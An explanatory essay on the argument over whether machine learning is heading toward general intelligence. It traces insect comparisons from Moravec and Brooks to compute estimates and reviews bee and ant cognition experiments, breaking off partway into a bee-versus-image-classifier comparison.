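# Is machine learning on a path to general intelligence? The argument from insects

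## The question, and where the comparison with insects came from

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, without being rebuilt for each. People have it, but a program that can only play chess does not. There is a long-standing dispute in artificial intelligence (AI) over whether machine learning is leading to general intelligence, and both sides have used insects in their arguments. Some people hold that machines began to behave like insects once they had an insect's computing power, so machines with a human's computing power should behave like humans. Others answer that no machine yet copes with the world as a fly or a bee does, and that current progress is therefore not leading to general intelligence.

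Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns its behaviour from data or practice, whereas older programs followed rules that a programmer wrote. Most of the systems in question today are neural networks, which are large webs of simple arithmetic units joined by connections whose strengths change during training. A large language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text and then usually train further by reward. Learning by trial, guided by a reward signal, is called reinforcement learning, and engineers also use it for programs that play video games or steer robots.

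Comparisons with brains depend on amounts of computing, and two different amounts are easy to confuse. Training compute is the computation used to produce a model, and running compute is the computation the model uses each time it acts. Computation is measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these a machine does per second. Writers in the 1980s and 1990s used MIPS (millions of instructions per second) or simply "ops". An instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference hardly matters here because estimates of what a brain can do are uncertain by factors of ten or more.

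Insects move about and look after themselves, so comparing machines with them requires a few more terms. A system is embodied if it senses and acts through a body, real or simulated, so that each action changes what it senses next. An environment is open-ended if its tasks and situations keep changing and nobody has listed them in advance, as in a meadow but not on a chessboard. Sample efficiency means how few examples or trials a learner needs to reach a given performance. Continual learning happens during use, without a separate training phase or the loss of earlier skills.

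### What "on a path" can mean

People who argue over whether machine learning is on a path to general intelligence are often defending or attacking different claims. There are at least three:

- Scaling current methods is enough. Larger networks, more data and more computing will produce general intelligence without any new idea.
- Current methods plus some additions are enough. Something is missing, perhaps a better kind of memory or a way to learn continually, but it will join on to what exists.
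- Current systems will speed the research that finds what is missing, even if the machine that results owes little to their design.

Suppose every honeybee has some ability that no language model has, and that no amount of extra data or computing supplies it. Then scaling is not enough, though an added component might still supply the ability. Even if nobody knows what that component is, present systems might help researchers find it sooner. A missing ability can therefore refute the claim about scaling while barely weakening the claim about research.

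### The two arguments in steps

Call the optimists' reasoning the compute-matching argument. It runs like this:

1. At some point machines came to have about as much computing power as an insect's nervous system.
2. At about the same point machines began to behave about as well as insects.
3. So machines reach an animal's level of behaviour at roughly the time when they reach its level of computing power.
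4. Machines have, or will soon have, about as much computing power as a human brain.
5. So machines should behave about as well as humans at roughly that time.

Steps 1 and 4 are about hardware, and both require a way to convert between nerve cells and computer operations. Step 2 requires a way to tell when a machine behaves as well as an insect. Step 3 generalises from very few cases and assumes that someone will have found the right programs by the time the hardware is available.

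The opposing argument is the missing-insect objection:

1. A whole insect copes with an open-ended environment. It finds food, dodges predators, reproduces and learns as it goes.
2. No machine matches a whole insect in the insect's own world.
3. If current methods were on a path to general intelligence, they would by now have produced a machine that matches so simple an animal.
4. So current methods are not on a path to general intelligence.

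Versions of the objection are decades old. In *The Flight of the Bee Wolf*, a column for the computer magazine BYTE, Smith (1990) compared a cruise missile with the bee wolf, a solitary wasp that hunts bees, and called the missile "downright stupid" beside it. In *Silicon Babies*, published in Scientific American, Wallich (1991) contrasted the ambition to build machines with human reasoning and self-awareness with their failure to match even a mayfly's competence in the real world, though he added "for now". More recently and more provocatively, the news site Mind Matters (2025) argued that if intelligence is simply the ability to navigate and survive in an environment, the best candidate for general intelligence is a fruit fly, not a neural network with billions of parameters. Few people on the other side would accept that definition, and a fruit fly's success in its own way of life does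 not show that it can take up a wide range of unfamiliar tasks.

The weak point of the objection is step 3, and its plausibility depends on what "on a path" means. The objection has some force against the claim that scaling is enough, but very little against the claim that current systems will speed up research, because a program can help an engineer without being able to land on a flower.

The argument that machines have matched insects and the argument that they haven't could both be right about the machines, because "insect-level" can mean matching an insect on one task, in movement, or in everything the insect does. The term is of little use unless the writer specifies which. A computer might tell two patterns apart as well as a bee does and still be very bad at finding its way back to a hive.

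One can also accept all of the missing-insect objection's claims about present machines and still dispute what they show about progress. The reply is that the generality of today's machines is a poor test of progress, because a line of research can be far along towards general machines while every machine it has produced is still narrow.

### Moravec's animals

The comparison owes more to Hans Moravec than to anyone else. He was a roboticist who wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford in the 1970s and later directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec complained that AI researchers were using machines a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at things like seeing and hearing. He drew a chart with animals and computers on the same scales. A bee, with a million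 brain cells and behaviour he described as "fast and interesting, but stereotyped", stood beside the largest scientific computers of the day. He placed it roughly ten times above the newer model of the PDP-10, the standard computer of AI laboratories.

He compared AI with the history of flight, arguing that an aeroplane is very hard to design without enough power for its weight, but that even a roof shingle will fly if it has enough power. Refinements come after the first clumsy successes, and he expected the same in AI. More computing would let researchers try schemes that were then impractical, and the resulting programs, though inefficient, would help to improve themselves. This is an early form of the claim that current systems will speed up AI research.

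John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI laboratory, was not persuaded. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), a reply to an earlier paper of Moravec's, he wrote that nothing guaranteed that the field's current ideas would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times what Moravec thought necessary. He also thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if somebody programmed them well enough. If both claims are right, faster hardware is neither sufficient nor necessary, and computing power is a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive. People who make the compute-matching argument have had to answer this objection ever since.

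Ten years later, Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) estimated that laboratory computers had become roughly as powerful as insects' nervous systems, and described the minds of the best machines as closer to those of insects than to those of humans. He considered this a giant leap for a few decades' work. In the book's opening sentence, which Kirkus Reviews (1988) quoted at the start of its review, he forecast that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years.

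Moravec's remark about insects was brief, but he had at least one example of insect behaviour to go with it. He had described a program for a robot that fetches a cup. If the robot cannot open a closed door, it repeats "knock knock" until somebody comes. Moravec compared this with a wasp that paralyses a caterpillar, carries it to her burrow, puts it down outside, opens the burrow and then drags the caterpillar in. If an experimenter moves the caterpillar a short distance while she is at the entrance, she fetches it back and goes through the motions of opening the burrow again, although it is already open. The cycle can apparently continue until either the wasp or the experimenter is exhausted. To keep the robot from getting stuck in the same way, Moravec proposed a module that detects repetition and produces a weak pain signal each time, so that the robot could become bored.

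This compares how the robot and the wasp actually behave, which most claims of this kind do not do. But it compares only how they fail. That both can get stuck in a loop does not show that the robot can do what the wasp normally does when nobody moves her caterpillar. Smith's bee wolf is also a wasp that digs burrows and stocks them with paralysed prey, and he drew the opposite conclusion from it.

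Moravec (1991) then gave a timetable in *The Universal Robot*. The best robots of the day, he wrote, had computers just powerful enough to simulate an insect's nervous system, and industry used them to spray-paint and weld cars and to assemble electronics. He expected robots with roughly the brain power of a reptile between 2000 and 2010, followed by robots that learned like small mammals, then robots that could simulate their surroundings and might be as smart as monkeys, and finally robots that reasoned, between 2030 and 2040. Each stage adds a faculty as well as more computing power, so he was forecasting additions to existing methods as well as scaling.

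He started with perception and movement because they had proved harder for machines than reasoning. By 1965 programs could prove theorems and solve calculus problems, and researchers judged them about as good as college freshmen. When laboratories attached cameras and arms to their computers in the early 1970s, the best resulting robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed. The observation that tasks hard for people, such as chess, are often easier for machines than perception and movement is now called Moravec's paradox. Because insects are good at perception and movement, they are a more demanding standard than they sound.

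In the preface to his next book, Moravec (1998) wrote that the projections in *Mind Children* had held up pretty well, with one big exception: there were still no mobile robots to help around the house. In 1988, he wrote, several small companies had cleaning, security and transport robots that followed prearranged paths by sensing walls and special markers, "somewhat like insects".

### Brooks's robots

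Rodney Brooks, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), saw the insect as a design to copy. Science Musings (1990), a column published that July, describes the "Insect Lab" he ran there. The idea behind the lab was that insects get on very well with very little brain, so small robots might manage with something like instinct, while other researchers were using enormous computers to imitate human thinking.

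A typical mobile robot of the time worked in a cycle. It took in camera images, built a model of the room, planned a route through the model, and only then moved. If the model was wrong, or somebody moved a chair in the meantime, the plan was wrong too. Brooks did without the model and built the control system from layers that all ran at once, each a simple but complete link from sensors to motors. In Allen, an early robot on wheels, the lowest layer only kept the robot from hitting things. Another layer made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places that its sensors had picked out. A higher layer could briefly override the signals of a lower one, but the lower one kept working, so a robot crossing a room would still swerve for a person who stepped in front of it. The robot had no central program to choose what to do next. It also had no map, because Brooks saw no point in storing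 one when the robot could read its sensors again whenever it needed to know where the wall was.

Allen's successor, Herbert, had a gripper arm and rolled around the laboratory taking soda cans off people's desks. Its behaviours were coordinated largely through the world. When the wheels stopped turning, the arm began to reach, and when something came between the fingers, they closed. These robots showed that small, partly independent circuits, each responding to its own sensors, could add up to purposeful-looking activity. They also needed perfectly smooth, flat floors, as the Geophysical Institute's *Drop That Swatter* points out. Brooks turned to legs for rough ground, and again to insects, which don't fall far when they stumble. Genghis, from the late 1980s, had six legs, each with its own small circuits. Its gait emerged from the way these circuits affected one another, and no part of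 the program described walking as a whole. Further layers let the robot clamber over obstacles and follow a warm body around the room.

Brooks was more careful than Moravec about what he claimed, and more serious about it. He set out to reach an insect's intelligence first and then a human's, reasoning that evolution had spent far longer on perception and movement than on what came afterwards. He does not seem to have said that Genghis equalled an insect, only that robots of this kind had, or nearly had, important parts of an insect's competence, chiefly walking and getting round obstacles. Apparently that was close enough for him, and in 1993 he began work on Cog, a humanoid with a head, a torso and arms, without attempting any animal in between.

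Brooks may not have fully reproduced an insect by then. A six-legged machine that walks over books and follows a warm body matches, at best, some of an insect's movement. It does not feed itself, find a nest or learn which flowers to visit. But Brooks did show that a surprising amount of lifelike movement needs very little computing, which is a problem for anyone who wants to judge a machine's level of intelligence by its processor speed.

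### From the retina to the whole brain

By the late 1990s the comparison had numbers attached. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, took his exchange rate from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understand it well and robot vision programs do a similar job. The human retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Multiplied out,

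10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second,

which is 1,000 MIPS. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. (In 1991 he had put the brain at ten trillion operations per second, ten times less.) He did not suppose that this would be enough to simulate real neurons one by one. The figure is for efficient programs that do the work of a thousand neurons at a time.

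Moravec had some evidence that ability rises with computing power, at least in vision. One MIPS was enough to follow a white line or a white spot. Ten MIPS was enough to track complex patches of grey, as cruise missiles did, and 100 MIPS was enough to follow a road, as Carnegie Mellon's self-driving Navlab did. He also saw support in chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS for chess, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. This support is weaker than it looks, because Moravec offers no separate measurement of how much brainpower Kasparov could apply to chess, and a thirtieth is just the fraction needed to make his figure for the brain match Deep Blue's computing power.

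Both sides build on an observation from the same paper, in which Moravec wrote that computers had "barely matched insect mentality" in half a century. Many experienced AI researchers concluded from this that human-level machines were centuries off. Moravec disagreed because he had an explanation for the slow progress. Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI budgets shrank and more groups shared the money, so the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS in 1990. If a lack of computing power had held the field back, its slow progress in those decades could not be used to predict its later progress.

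The philosopher Nick Bostrom adopted this explanation in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), arguing that AI's past disappointments were no evidence against its future success because the hardware of the time had been too weak. He wrote that the computers of the 1970s had computing power comparable to that of insects, and added, "They also achieved approximately insect-level intelligence." This passage contains the first two steps of the compute-matching argument. Bostrom does not say which computer, insect or behaviour he means, and people still dispute how far to trust a remark of this kind.

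His estimates for human-level performance are more explicit. He took the lower one, 10^14 operations per second, from Moravec. He calculated the upper one by counting signals between neurons, using about 10^11 neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another), about 100 signals a second at each synapse, and about 5 bits in each signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he gives as 10^17. The upper figure is a thousand times the lower because it is based on the assumption that a computer must imitate every neuron separately, while the lower one is based on the assumption that efficient programs can stand in for large groups of neurons, as they can in the retina.

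Bostrom calculated that if processor speeds kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, the best supercomputers would pass the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for machines that powerful. He thought AI would also require learning enough about how the brain is organised and how it learns, for which his "wild guess" was fifteen years. His prediction for the lower figure held. In a 2005 postscript he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, but also that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. This does not refute him, given the allowances he had made, but it does show that people can have a brain's worth of computing and still be far from knowing how to use it. By 2008 he thought superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds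 in practically every field, had less than an even chance of arriving by 2033.

Hal Hardenbergh, a hardware engineer, reviewed Moravec's forecast for programmers in 1995. In *Robots Around Us*, he reported that Moravec did not much mind being wrong by a factor of a hundred, because computers were improving tenfold every seven years and the error would therefore move the date by only fourteen years. Hardenbergh himself expected the pace to slow. Fourteen years either way may be acceptable in a forecast half a century ahead, but a factor of a hundred is a large error when deciding whether a machine has caught up with an insect. Moravec's 1998 paper calls 1 MIPS "barely insect power" and also rates the 100-MIPS Navlab level with a housefly. At his rate of 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, 1 MIPS corresponds to a thousand neurons, the number he had given to slugs and worms in 1978.

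The comparison returned in the late 2010s. People who forecast AI progress often said that recent systems, many of them trained with reinforcement learning, had reached roughly the level of insects, and inferred that human-level machines might be close. By then, people had been claiming for about thirty years that machines were at or near insect level. They had said this about 1970s mainframes, paint-spraying arms, a six-legged walker and programs that learned to play video games.

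## What insects can do, and how it is known

Many people who called a machine insect-level seem to have pictured insects as like Moravec's wasp, stuck in a fixed routine. Biologists used to think much the same. Karl von Frisch, who discovered that honeybees dance to tell their nestmates where food is, wrote in 1962 that a bee's brain is the size of a grass seed and "is not made for thinking". Giurfa (2025), in *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains*, starts from this remark and reviews several decades of experiments that count against it.

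### The size of the brain

A honeybee's brain takes up less than a cubic millimetre and has about a million neurons. In a survey of what small-brained animals can do, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, puts the number of synapses in a bee's brain at about a billion. By the survey's figures, a human brain has 86 billion neurons and a thousand trillion synapses, which is 86,000 times as many neurons as a bee's but a million times as many synapses. Estimates of how much computing power a brain is equivalent to therefore depend on whether they are based on neurons or synapses.

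The bee's synapse count is also approximate. Lars Chittka, who studies bees at Queen Mary University of London, says in WBFO's *How do tiny little bee brains do so much?* that a single bee neuron might connect with 10,000 or even 100,000 other cells. A billion synapses among a million neurons is an average of only a thousand each, so he was presumably describing the best-connected cells.

A fruit fly's brain has roughly 140,000 neurons, about a seventh as many as a bee's, and 50 million synapses. The fly count is more certain than the bee count because in 2024 researchers published a connectome of an adult fly's brain, a map of all its neurons and the connections between them. Ants have about 250,000 neurons.

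Some differences between insect brains are larger than their neuron counts suggest. In a commentary in Science, which Nautilus' *The Small But Mighty Brains of Bumblebees* summarises, Chittka and Stanley Heinze point out that bumblebees have about fifty times as many Kenyon cells as fruit flies. Kenyon cells are neurons that form memories in the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures in the insect brain. According to Infobae's *Por qué el tamaño del cerebro de los abejorros cuestiona lo conocido* (2026), the two biologists think that the extra cells let a bee keep more memories without interference between them, and that bees may not have needed any wholly new kind of neural algorithm. That would fit the view that scaling is enough for machines too. But bumblebees also have navigation circuits that fruit flies lack, and the commentary reports no new experiments.

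Experimenters have learned part of what the mushroom bodies do by switching them off. In work that Giurfa describes, they held honeybees in small tubes and gave them sugar after odour A and after odour B, but nothing after a mixture of the two. A bee that simply added up its expectations for A and B would stick out its tongue most readily for the mixture. Untreated bees learned not to respond to the mixture. Bees with a local anaesthetic in their mushroom bodies did not learn this, although they could still learn that a mixture of two other odours brought no sugar. So a bee can form simple associations without working mushroom bodies, but seems to need them when what a smell predicts depends on which other smell comes with it.

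### Testing bees in a maze

Many of the claims about concepts in bees come from experiments in Y-mazes. A bee flies in through an entrance that displays a pattern, the sample, and reaches a chamber where the path splits into two arms, each displaying a pattern. One arm offers sugar water and the other offers nothing, or bitter quinine. The experimenter marks each bee with a spot of colour to recognise it, and the bee keeps coming back for the sugar. A bee that guesses will be right about half the time.

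Scores during training prove little, since the bee may have memorised which patterns are rewarded. The transfer test matters more. In this test, the experimenter shows the bee patterns it has never seen and removes the reward, so that the bee can't learn the answer during the test. The average score can still be ambiguous, because 65% could mean that every bee chooses correctly about two times in three, or that 30% of the bees always choose correctly while the rest guess.

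Giurfa and his colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in 2001. They rewarded honeybees for choosing whatever matched the sample. Bees trained only on colours chose the matching grating when they were first shown vertical and horizontal black-and-white gratings. Bees trained on gratings or odours also transferred the rule to colours. AI Impacts reports that the bees scored between 70 and 80% on tests like these after about 60 training runs. Other bees learned to choose whatever differed from the sample.

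These bees may not have a concept of sameness. A bee could do all of this if the sample left a brief trace in memory that made the same thing seem familiar a moment later, and if the bee had learned to fly towards whatever seemed familiar. A bee remembers the sample for about five seconds, which is long enough. That would be a good deal less than a person means by "same", but the bees can still match colours, gratings and smells, including ones they have never met in the maze, and this was most of what made the result interesting. Not every insect can do it. In a similar experiment with odours, ants reached up to 65% at picking the different odour but never rose above chance at picking the same one.

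The claim that bees understand "above" and "below" is more doubtful, because a simpler explanation could account for their performance. Honeybees learned in about 30 trials to choose a shape above a horizontal bar, or below it, and scored about 75% with new shapes. They still scored 70% when the experimenters varied the height of the bar. But a bee that approaches each display from below and looks at the lower figure first only has to check whether that figure is the bar. If it is, the shape must be above. Varying the bar's height does not rule this out, because the bee still sees the lower figure first. In 2018 Marie-Geneviève Guiraud and colleagues filmed honeybees at such a task with high-speed cameras and concluded that they can turn it into a simple discrimination by inspecting the figures one at a time. Solving the task this way isn't evidence that bees have a concept of above or below.

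Honeybees can also tell small numbers apart. In a Y-maze, they matched displays of two or three items by number even when the colours, shapes and arrangement changed, though they did worse with four. Other bees learned to choose the smaller of two numbers between one and four. Once they had passed 80% correct, the experimenters gave them a choice between one item and a blank card, and the bees chose the blank card about 64% of the time. They found it easier to tell a blank card from six items than from one, as one would expect if they treated zero as a quantity.

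In the most ambitious of these experiments, a blue sample meant "choose the display with one more item" and a yellow sample meant "choose the display with one fewer". After 100 training trials, the bees chose correctly about 65% of the time when the sample had three items, a number not used for samples in training.

The experimenters controlled for cues other than number, since a display with more dots usually also has more edges and more dark area. Even if the controls worked, 65% is modest for addition, and the bee is choosing a slightly fuller or slightly emptier display according to a colour. Oddly, bees that had learned to go from a symbol to a number could not do the reverse. Giurfa himself allows that when bees sort patterns into categories, by symmetry for example, they may need only visual feature detectors that have become linked to reward.

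### Rhythm across speeds and senses

Bumblebees may be able to recognise a rhythm. Zeng, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible, abstract rhythm perception in bumblebees*, put flashing lights into artificial flowers. One repeating sequence, such as long-short-long, meant sugar, and another, such as short-short-long-long, meant quinine. According to Nautilus' *Bumblebees Bounce to the Beat* (2026), nearly all of the twenty bees in the first experiment preferred the sugar sequence once the sugar was gone. In a follow-up, the sequences differed only in rhythm, not in brightness or number of flashes, and the bees still told them apart. They also recognised the sequences when the experimenters played them faster or slower.

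The last step was a maze with a floor that vibrated at the junction. One rhythm meant the sugar was to the left, and the other meant it was to the right. Bees that had learned this then followed the same rhythms when they were presented as flashes of light instead of vibrations.

*Rhythm abstraction in bumble bees remains inconclusive* (Ning, ten Cate and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is premature to conclude that bees form an abstract representation of rhythm. A blog post on the critique, *Do bumble bees sense rhythmic patterns?* (2026), gives the main reason. When a person slows down a tune, the notes and silences stretch in the same proportion. In the bees' test, the flashes changed length but the dark gaps reportedly stayed at 100 milliseconds. Part of each sequence was therefore the same at every speed, and a bee could have relied on a fragment, such as one particular flash and gap,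 or on whether a short flash came twice in a row. Bumblebees can use the length of a flash, since Davidson (2025), in *Duration discrimination in the bumblebee Bombus terrestris*, found that they tell shorter flashes from longer ones even when the total amount of light is equal.

Zeng and colleagues say they balanced the sequences to exclude such local cues, so the dispute is mostly about what happened when the speed changed. The fixed gaps do not explain the transfer from vibration to light, though a bee that relied on two short pulses in a row might have used the same cue in both senses. It seems reasonably safe to conclude that a bumblebee can learn a timed pattern in one sense and recognise at least part of it in another.

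Barron (2026), in *Flexible abstract rhythm perception in bumble bees*, says that bees learn this sort of task faster than the best AI and are better at abstraction. The announcement describes no test of a machine, so this is an expert's impression rather than an experimental result.

### Puzzles, and learning from other bees

Puzzles are harder to solve by luck than mazes that offer only two choices. In one experiment, bumblebees learned that a blue disc carried sugar, and the experimenters then put the disc, with a string attached, under a sheet of plexiglass. Only 2 of 110 bees worked out on their own, within two five-minute sessions, that pulling the string brought the disc out. About 60% learned it with training or a demonstration. None learned when the demonstrator used a nylon string too thin for the bees to see, so those that learned from demonstrations had apparently been attending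 to the string. Untrained bees could also learn to pull the string from bees that already knew how.

Alice Bridges and colleagues built a box that no bee seems able to open unaided. A bee has to push a blue tab out of the way before it can push a red tab and reach the sugar, and it gets no reward for the first push. Colonies had the box for 36 or 72 hours in total, spread over 12 or 24 days, and no bee solved it. The longer period was up to a third of a bumblebee's foraging life, which lasts about eight days, according to ScienceAlert's *Bees Reveal a Human-Like Collective Intelligence We Never Knew Existed*. The researchers had to teach some bees by adding a reward after the first step. Untrained bees then learned the whole sequence from these demonstrators without the extra reward.

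Bumblebees can improve on behavior they copy. In an earlier experiment, some learned to roll a ball to a goal for sugar, and bees that had watched them found a more efficient way to do it than the one they had seen.

The strongest evidence that a bumblebee can solve a new problem without a teacher comes from *Spontaneous problem-solving in bumble bees* (Bhambore and colleagues, 2026). The researchers taught bees that a blue artificial flower on the floor meant sugar, and let them find out that a small polystyrene ball would move. Then they put the flower on the ceiling of a chamber too low to fly in and slightly too high for a standing bee to reach. Nobody had shown the bees how to use the ball as a step, but 16 of 22 rolled it to the right place, climbed on it and reached the flower (Kovac, 2026, *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems*).

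Bumblebees, however, like rolling balls and will do it for no reward. Olli Loukola, one of the experimenters, acknowledges in NPR's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* (2026) that the bees might have been playing until the ball ended up in a useful place. His group therefore let bees look round two compartments, one of which had the flower, and then hid the flower by switching to red light, which bees see poorly. According to РБК-Украина's *Сообразительность шмелей подтвердили ученые*, 23 of 30 bees took the ball to where the flower had been. If each bee had been equally likely to end up in either compartment, 23 or more would have reached the flower's compartment in fewer than three experiments out of a thousand. Random play is therefore a poor explanation. The bees may still tend to take whatever they are rolling towards a place they remember as good, which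 would require less foresight than planning to build a step.

A very few bees hung from the ceiling and tried to drink upside down, which nobody had planned for. The researchers could not count this as a success, though it may be the most insect-like solution.

### Finding the way home

A desert ant searches for food along a winding path and then runs home in nearly a straight line, often over ground with no useful landmarks. If an experimenter moves the ant from the food to a spot some way off, it runs in the direction and for about the distance that would have taken it home from the food, and then begins to search for the nest. So the ant must have stored the direction and distance home.

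Biologists call this path integration. Bees do it too, and it has four steps:

1. The insect reads its heading from the sky, using the sun and the pattern of polarised light around it.
2. It measures how far it has gone. A walking ant does something like counting its steps, while a flying bee uses the speed at which the scene below streams past its eyes.
3. It combines heading and distance for each short stretch and adds the result to a running total.
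4. It reverses the total to get the way home.

If stretch i has length dᵢ and heading θᵢ, measured clockwise from north, the running total has two parts:

north = Σ dᵢ cos θᵢ and east = Σ dᵢ sin θᵢ

The nest is then √(north² + east²) away, in the opposite direction. An ant that walks 40 metres north and then 30 metres east has covered 70 metres, but its nest is 50 metres away, about 37 degrees west of due south.

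In 2006, Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues tested the step counter by changing the length of desert ants' legs after the ants had walked to food. They glued pig-bristle stilts to the legs of some ants and shortened the legs of others. On the way home, the ants on stilts overshot the nest by about half the distance, and the ants with shortened legs began searching for it a little beyond halfway. Both groups had apparently taken as many steps as on the way out.

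Neuroscientists think that the calculation happens in the central complex, in the middle of the insect brain. In fruit flies, part of it is a ring of neurons with one patch of activity, which moves round the ring like a compass needle as the fly turns. Other cells respond to the speed at which the scene streams past. In the leading model, based on the wiring of a bee's brain, another set of cells keeps the running total. Each cell stands for one compass direction and builds up activity as the insect travels that way. To guide the insect home, the circuit compares this stored pattern with the present heading and turns the insect towards the side where the two match better. Experimenters have recorded the compass directly, but the evidence for the running total comes mostly from anatomy and simulation. Infobae also reports a more speculative idea from Chittka and Heinze, that extra circuits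 in the bumblebee's central complex may let the bee store several routes and choose among them.

Small errors in heading and distance add up over a long trip, so a forager also learns what the surroundings look like. Ants rely less on path integration in places they know by sight. Honeybees sometimes use landmarks to judge how far they have gone. Chittka and Karl Geiger trained bees to find a feeder between the third and fourth of a row of large yellow tents, and then spaced the tents further apart. About 80% of the bees went to a feeder at the old distance, and about 20% flew on to one past the third tent. So most went by distance, but a minority seem to have counted the tents, or at least used them in a way that had the same effect.

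### What a bee inherits and what it learns

A hungry bee instinctively sticks out its tongue when sugar touches its antennae. It has to learn that a particular smell comes before sugar, but a single pairing can be enough to leave a memory. Navigation also combines inherited and learned abilities. The bee inherits the machinery for adding up its movements, and starts a new total on every trip, but it has to learn where its hive is and what the landmarks look like.

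A comparison between insects and machines is fairer if it judges performance regardless of where an ability came from, and separately judges how fast the animal or machine learns something new. If only learned abilities counted, a robot with a hand-written walking program would get no credit for walking, but neither would an ant, and the comparison would leave out most of what makes an insect hard to match. If only finished performance counted, a robot that could visit ten kinds of flower would look as good as a bee, even if it could not learn to visit an eleventh. Brooks's walking robot Genghis would do respectably on part of the performance test and fail the learning test.

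Bees learn some things almost at once, such as that blue means food, but they needed about 30 trials for the rule about the bar, 60 for sameness and 100 for arithmetic. So much training gives a bee many chances to find a shortcut, but it doesn't show that the bee found one, and the transfer tests are meant to catch the cruder shortcuts. The ball experiment avoids much of this problem because nobody trained the bees on the solution. The trial counts also don't measure learning from nothing, since a bee starts with working eyes, detectors for edges and colours, and a strong inclination to search for food.

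Insects can learn some unfamiliar tasks, mostly ones close to foraging, but fail at others that do not look much harder. Felicity Muth, who also studies bumblebees, warned after the ball-to-goal experiment that people think of intelligence in human terms, whereas the bees had used a very specific form of cognition that serves them in their natural surroundings. Rolling a ball under a ceiling goes somewhat beyond those surroundings, but the reward still looked like a flower. Ants extended a simple left-right-left-right sequence correctly 72% of the time, but this fell to 43% when each turn came twice.

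### A checklist for the whole insect

A machine that matched a whole insect, as opposed to an insect in one maze, would have to do well on six counts:

- Breadth of repertoire. The same bee navigates, recognises flowers, learns smells and copies its nestmates, and does it all with one brain. A separate machine for each task would not be a match.
- Control of the body. The insect flies in gusts, lands on moving flowers and walks on uneven ground, so the machine needs a body that can do comparable things.
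- Learning speed. The count should start when the animal or the finished machine meets the new task, and earlier skills should survive the learning.
- Recovery from surprises. An ant in the wrong place starts a search when its path integration fails. Insects are not perfect at this, as Moravec's wasp shows, and a fair test would include cases where they get stuck.
- Survival without help. A forager finds its own fuel and avoids predators, and nobody comes to fetch it when it falls over. Reproduction belongs here as well, although a worker honeybee normally leaves that to the queen.
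- Energy use. A honeybee in flight runs its whole body, brain included, on a few hundredths of a watt, and gets the energy from sugar that it has collected or that its nestmates have stored.

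## The argument from matching computing power: a honeybee against an image classifier

For a long time the compute-matching argument rested on impressions of how insects and machines behave. Eleni Shor made one of the few attempts to check it with numbers, by taking a single task that both bees and machines can do and estimating how much computing each needs for it. Shor did the work as an intern at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on risks from AI, and posted it on the forum LessWrong in 2021 under the name guicost, with the title *How Does Bee Learning Compare with Machine Learning?*

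The purpose was to test a claim in a 2020 forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra wanted to estimate when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She argued that running such a system would take about as much computing power as a human brain uses. According to Shor, part of her evidence was that computer vision models were about as good as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of computing power.

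Shor tested this on few-shot image classification, which means sorting new images into categories after seeing only a few labelled examples of each. Shor chose the task mainly because bee researchers and machine learning researchers had both studied it. Shor also argued that a system able to learn new tasks quickly could have a large effect on the world, but admitted that this theoretical case was not very strong. Arithmetic would have been a bad choice, because a human brain uses a few quadrillion times as much computing as a desktop computer to add two numbers, and nobody thinks this helps to predict anything.

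### The bee in the maze

Shor took the bee's performance from an experiment that Shaowu Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. A honeybee flew into a maze with three chambers in a row. It saw a sample image on the back wall of the first chamber and left through a small hole in the middle of that image. From the second chamber it could see through a transparent wall into the third, where the far wall had four images, each with a tube at its centre. The tube in the matching image led to sugar water. The experimenters counted the first tube the bee landed on as its choice, so a bee that guessed would be right 25% of the time.

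The images came from four categories: star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes. In training, each bee only had to find the image identical to the sample. The experimenters kept changing the sample and moving the four images around, so a bee could not succeed by learning a position. After about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, and did equally well with sets of images they had never seen.

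In the next test, none of the four images was identical to the sample. The right answer was the one from the same category, such as a different landscape if the sample was a landscape. The bees again scored about 60%, although nobody had trained them to sort images by category.

The experimenters ruled out several simple explanations. When all four images were the same, the bees chose at random, so they were not smelling the sugar. They could match a colour image to a grey version of it, so they did not depend on colour. Bees in a separate experiment learned to tell apart pairs of images from the same category, so the bees were not just failing to see the difference between one landscape and another.

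Some doubts remain. The sugar stayed in place during the tests, so the bees could have kept learning, though the experimenters limited each test to about two visits per bee and trained the bees further between tests. The landscapes also all had sky at the top, vegetation at the bottom and a horizon in the middle. The experimenters acknowledged that a bee could do well by relying on a few features like these, without having anything like a person's idea of a landscape.

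### The classifier

For the machine, Shor chose a classifier that Lee, Maji and colleagues (2019) presented in *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization*. It works in three steps:

1. A neural network turns each image into a long list of numbers, its features.
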